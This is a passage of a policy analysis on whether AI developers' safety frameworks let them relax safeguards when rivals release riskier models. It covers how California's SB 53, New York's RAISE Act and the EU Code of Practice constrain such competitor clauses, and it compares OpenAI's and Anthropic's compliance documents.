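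OpenAI and Anthropic have also made statements that come close to setting an unconditional limit. OpenAI wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Neither statement includes an exception for a rival's advance. But OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's policy contain no equivalent limit, and Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei would recognise such a situation and then stop.

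Mowshowitz broadly supports Amodei's principles but worries that companies could meet requirements for risk reports and tests without becoming safer. Others object to giving the government this much power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulators trustworthy. Le Pogam also thinks the rules would favour established companies that can afford large legal teams, the same companies that are asking for the rules.

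### What the state laws require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. California now legally requires the largest developers to do so under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 is more limited than an earlier bill, SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened experts to advise on a new approach.

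Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report before deploying a new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A competitor clause can therefore make a legal difference. Suppose a company's framework requires filters on dangerous biology questions and has no competitor clause. If the company removed the filters after a rival released an unfiltered model, it would break the law unless it also changed its framework and published its reasons. A competitor clause would let it remove the filters without changing the framework, as long as it met the clause's conditions, so it might have to disclose less.

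SB 53 doesn't list acceptable reasons for a change either, so a developer could presumably cite a rival's conduct. The law does limit such comparisons in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a textbook or another source that isn't a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't exclude information just because a rival's chatbot already provides it. This limit affects which risks the framework must cover, not how strong the safeguards must be.

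California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share sale in November. A public finding that a company had broken its own rules would probably hurt it more, by damaging its reputation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, builds on California's law. Both laws apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare. A smaller developer with a dangerous model could therefore trigger a large company's competitor clause without having to publish its own framework. It is unconfirmed whether the final text of the RAISE Act covers comparisons to rivals' models.

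Anthropic now considers laws of this kind inadequate. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so quickly, and that governments need to play a larger role.

### Do the compliance documents repeat the clause?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate document for their legal duties, so their better-known frameworks aren't necessarily the ones the law requires them to follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it needs under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The document doesn't repeat the competitor clause or mention marginal risk. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for a rival's release.

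A rival's model could still influence the decision indirectly. OpenAI lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the evidence it may use to assess risk, without specifying whose models. It also sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so it could conclude that a risk was acceptable partly because attackers already had a similar model from another company.

OpenAI's legal framework covers smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework does. It applies to risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, whereas section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard and raised the risk of an attack that would kill 60 people, but not the risk of a much larger disaster, it might satisfy section 4.3 and still exceed the acceptable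 risk under its legal framework.

OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. If it relied on a rival's filters being weak, it should therefore record that its reasoning might no longer hold if the rival improved them. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish this record in full, though it does promise to publish material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the framework describes safeguards only in general terms, so OpenAI could probably relax a particular filter without changing the text.

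OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework covers cases where OpenAI goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if section 4.3 permits something that the legal framework forbids. In California, the legal framework should take priority, because it is the one OpenAI has designated under SB 53.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and described its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It praised the law for ensuring that developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition grows. About two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. SB 53 probably didn't require it to justify the change, because the commitment was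 in the voluntary policy. Mowshowitz cites the two documents as evidence that Anthropic will write one version for the law and another "for real". It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's compliance framework contains a competitor clause, or whether Google's compliance documents repeat Google's comparisons with other developers.

The EU Code of Practice goes further than SB 53, because developers that sign it commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it will review its framework for the Code at least once a year and draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow it. It also says it will update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds.

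The Code largely lets developers judge what is acceptable. It is unclear whether EU regulators would accept a rival's poorly protected model as part of a developer's justification. If they did, a developer could make the marginal-risk argument under the Code without a separate competitor clause, much as Google DeepMind can in its safety reviews.
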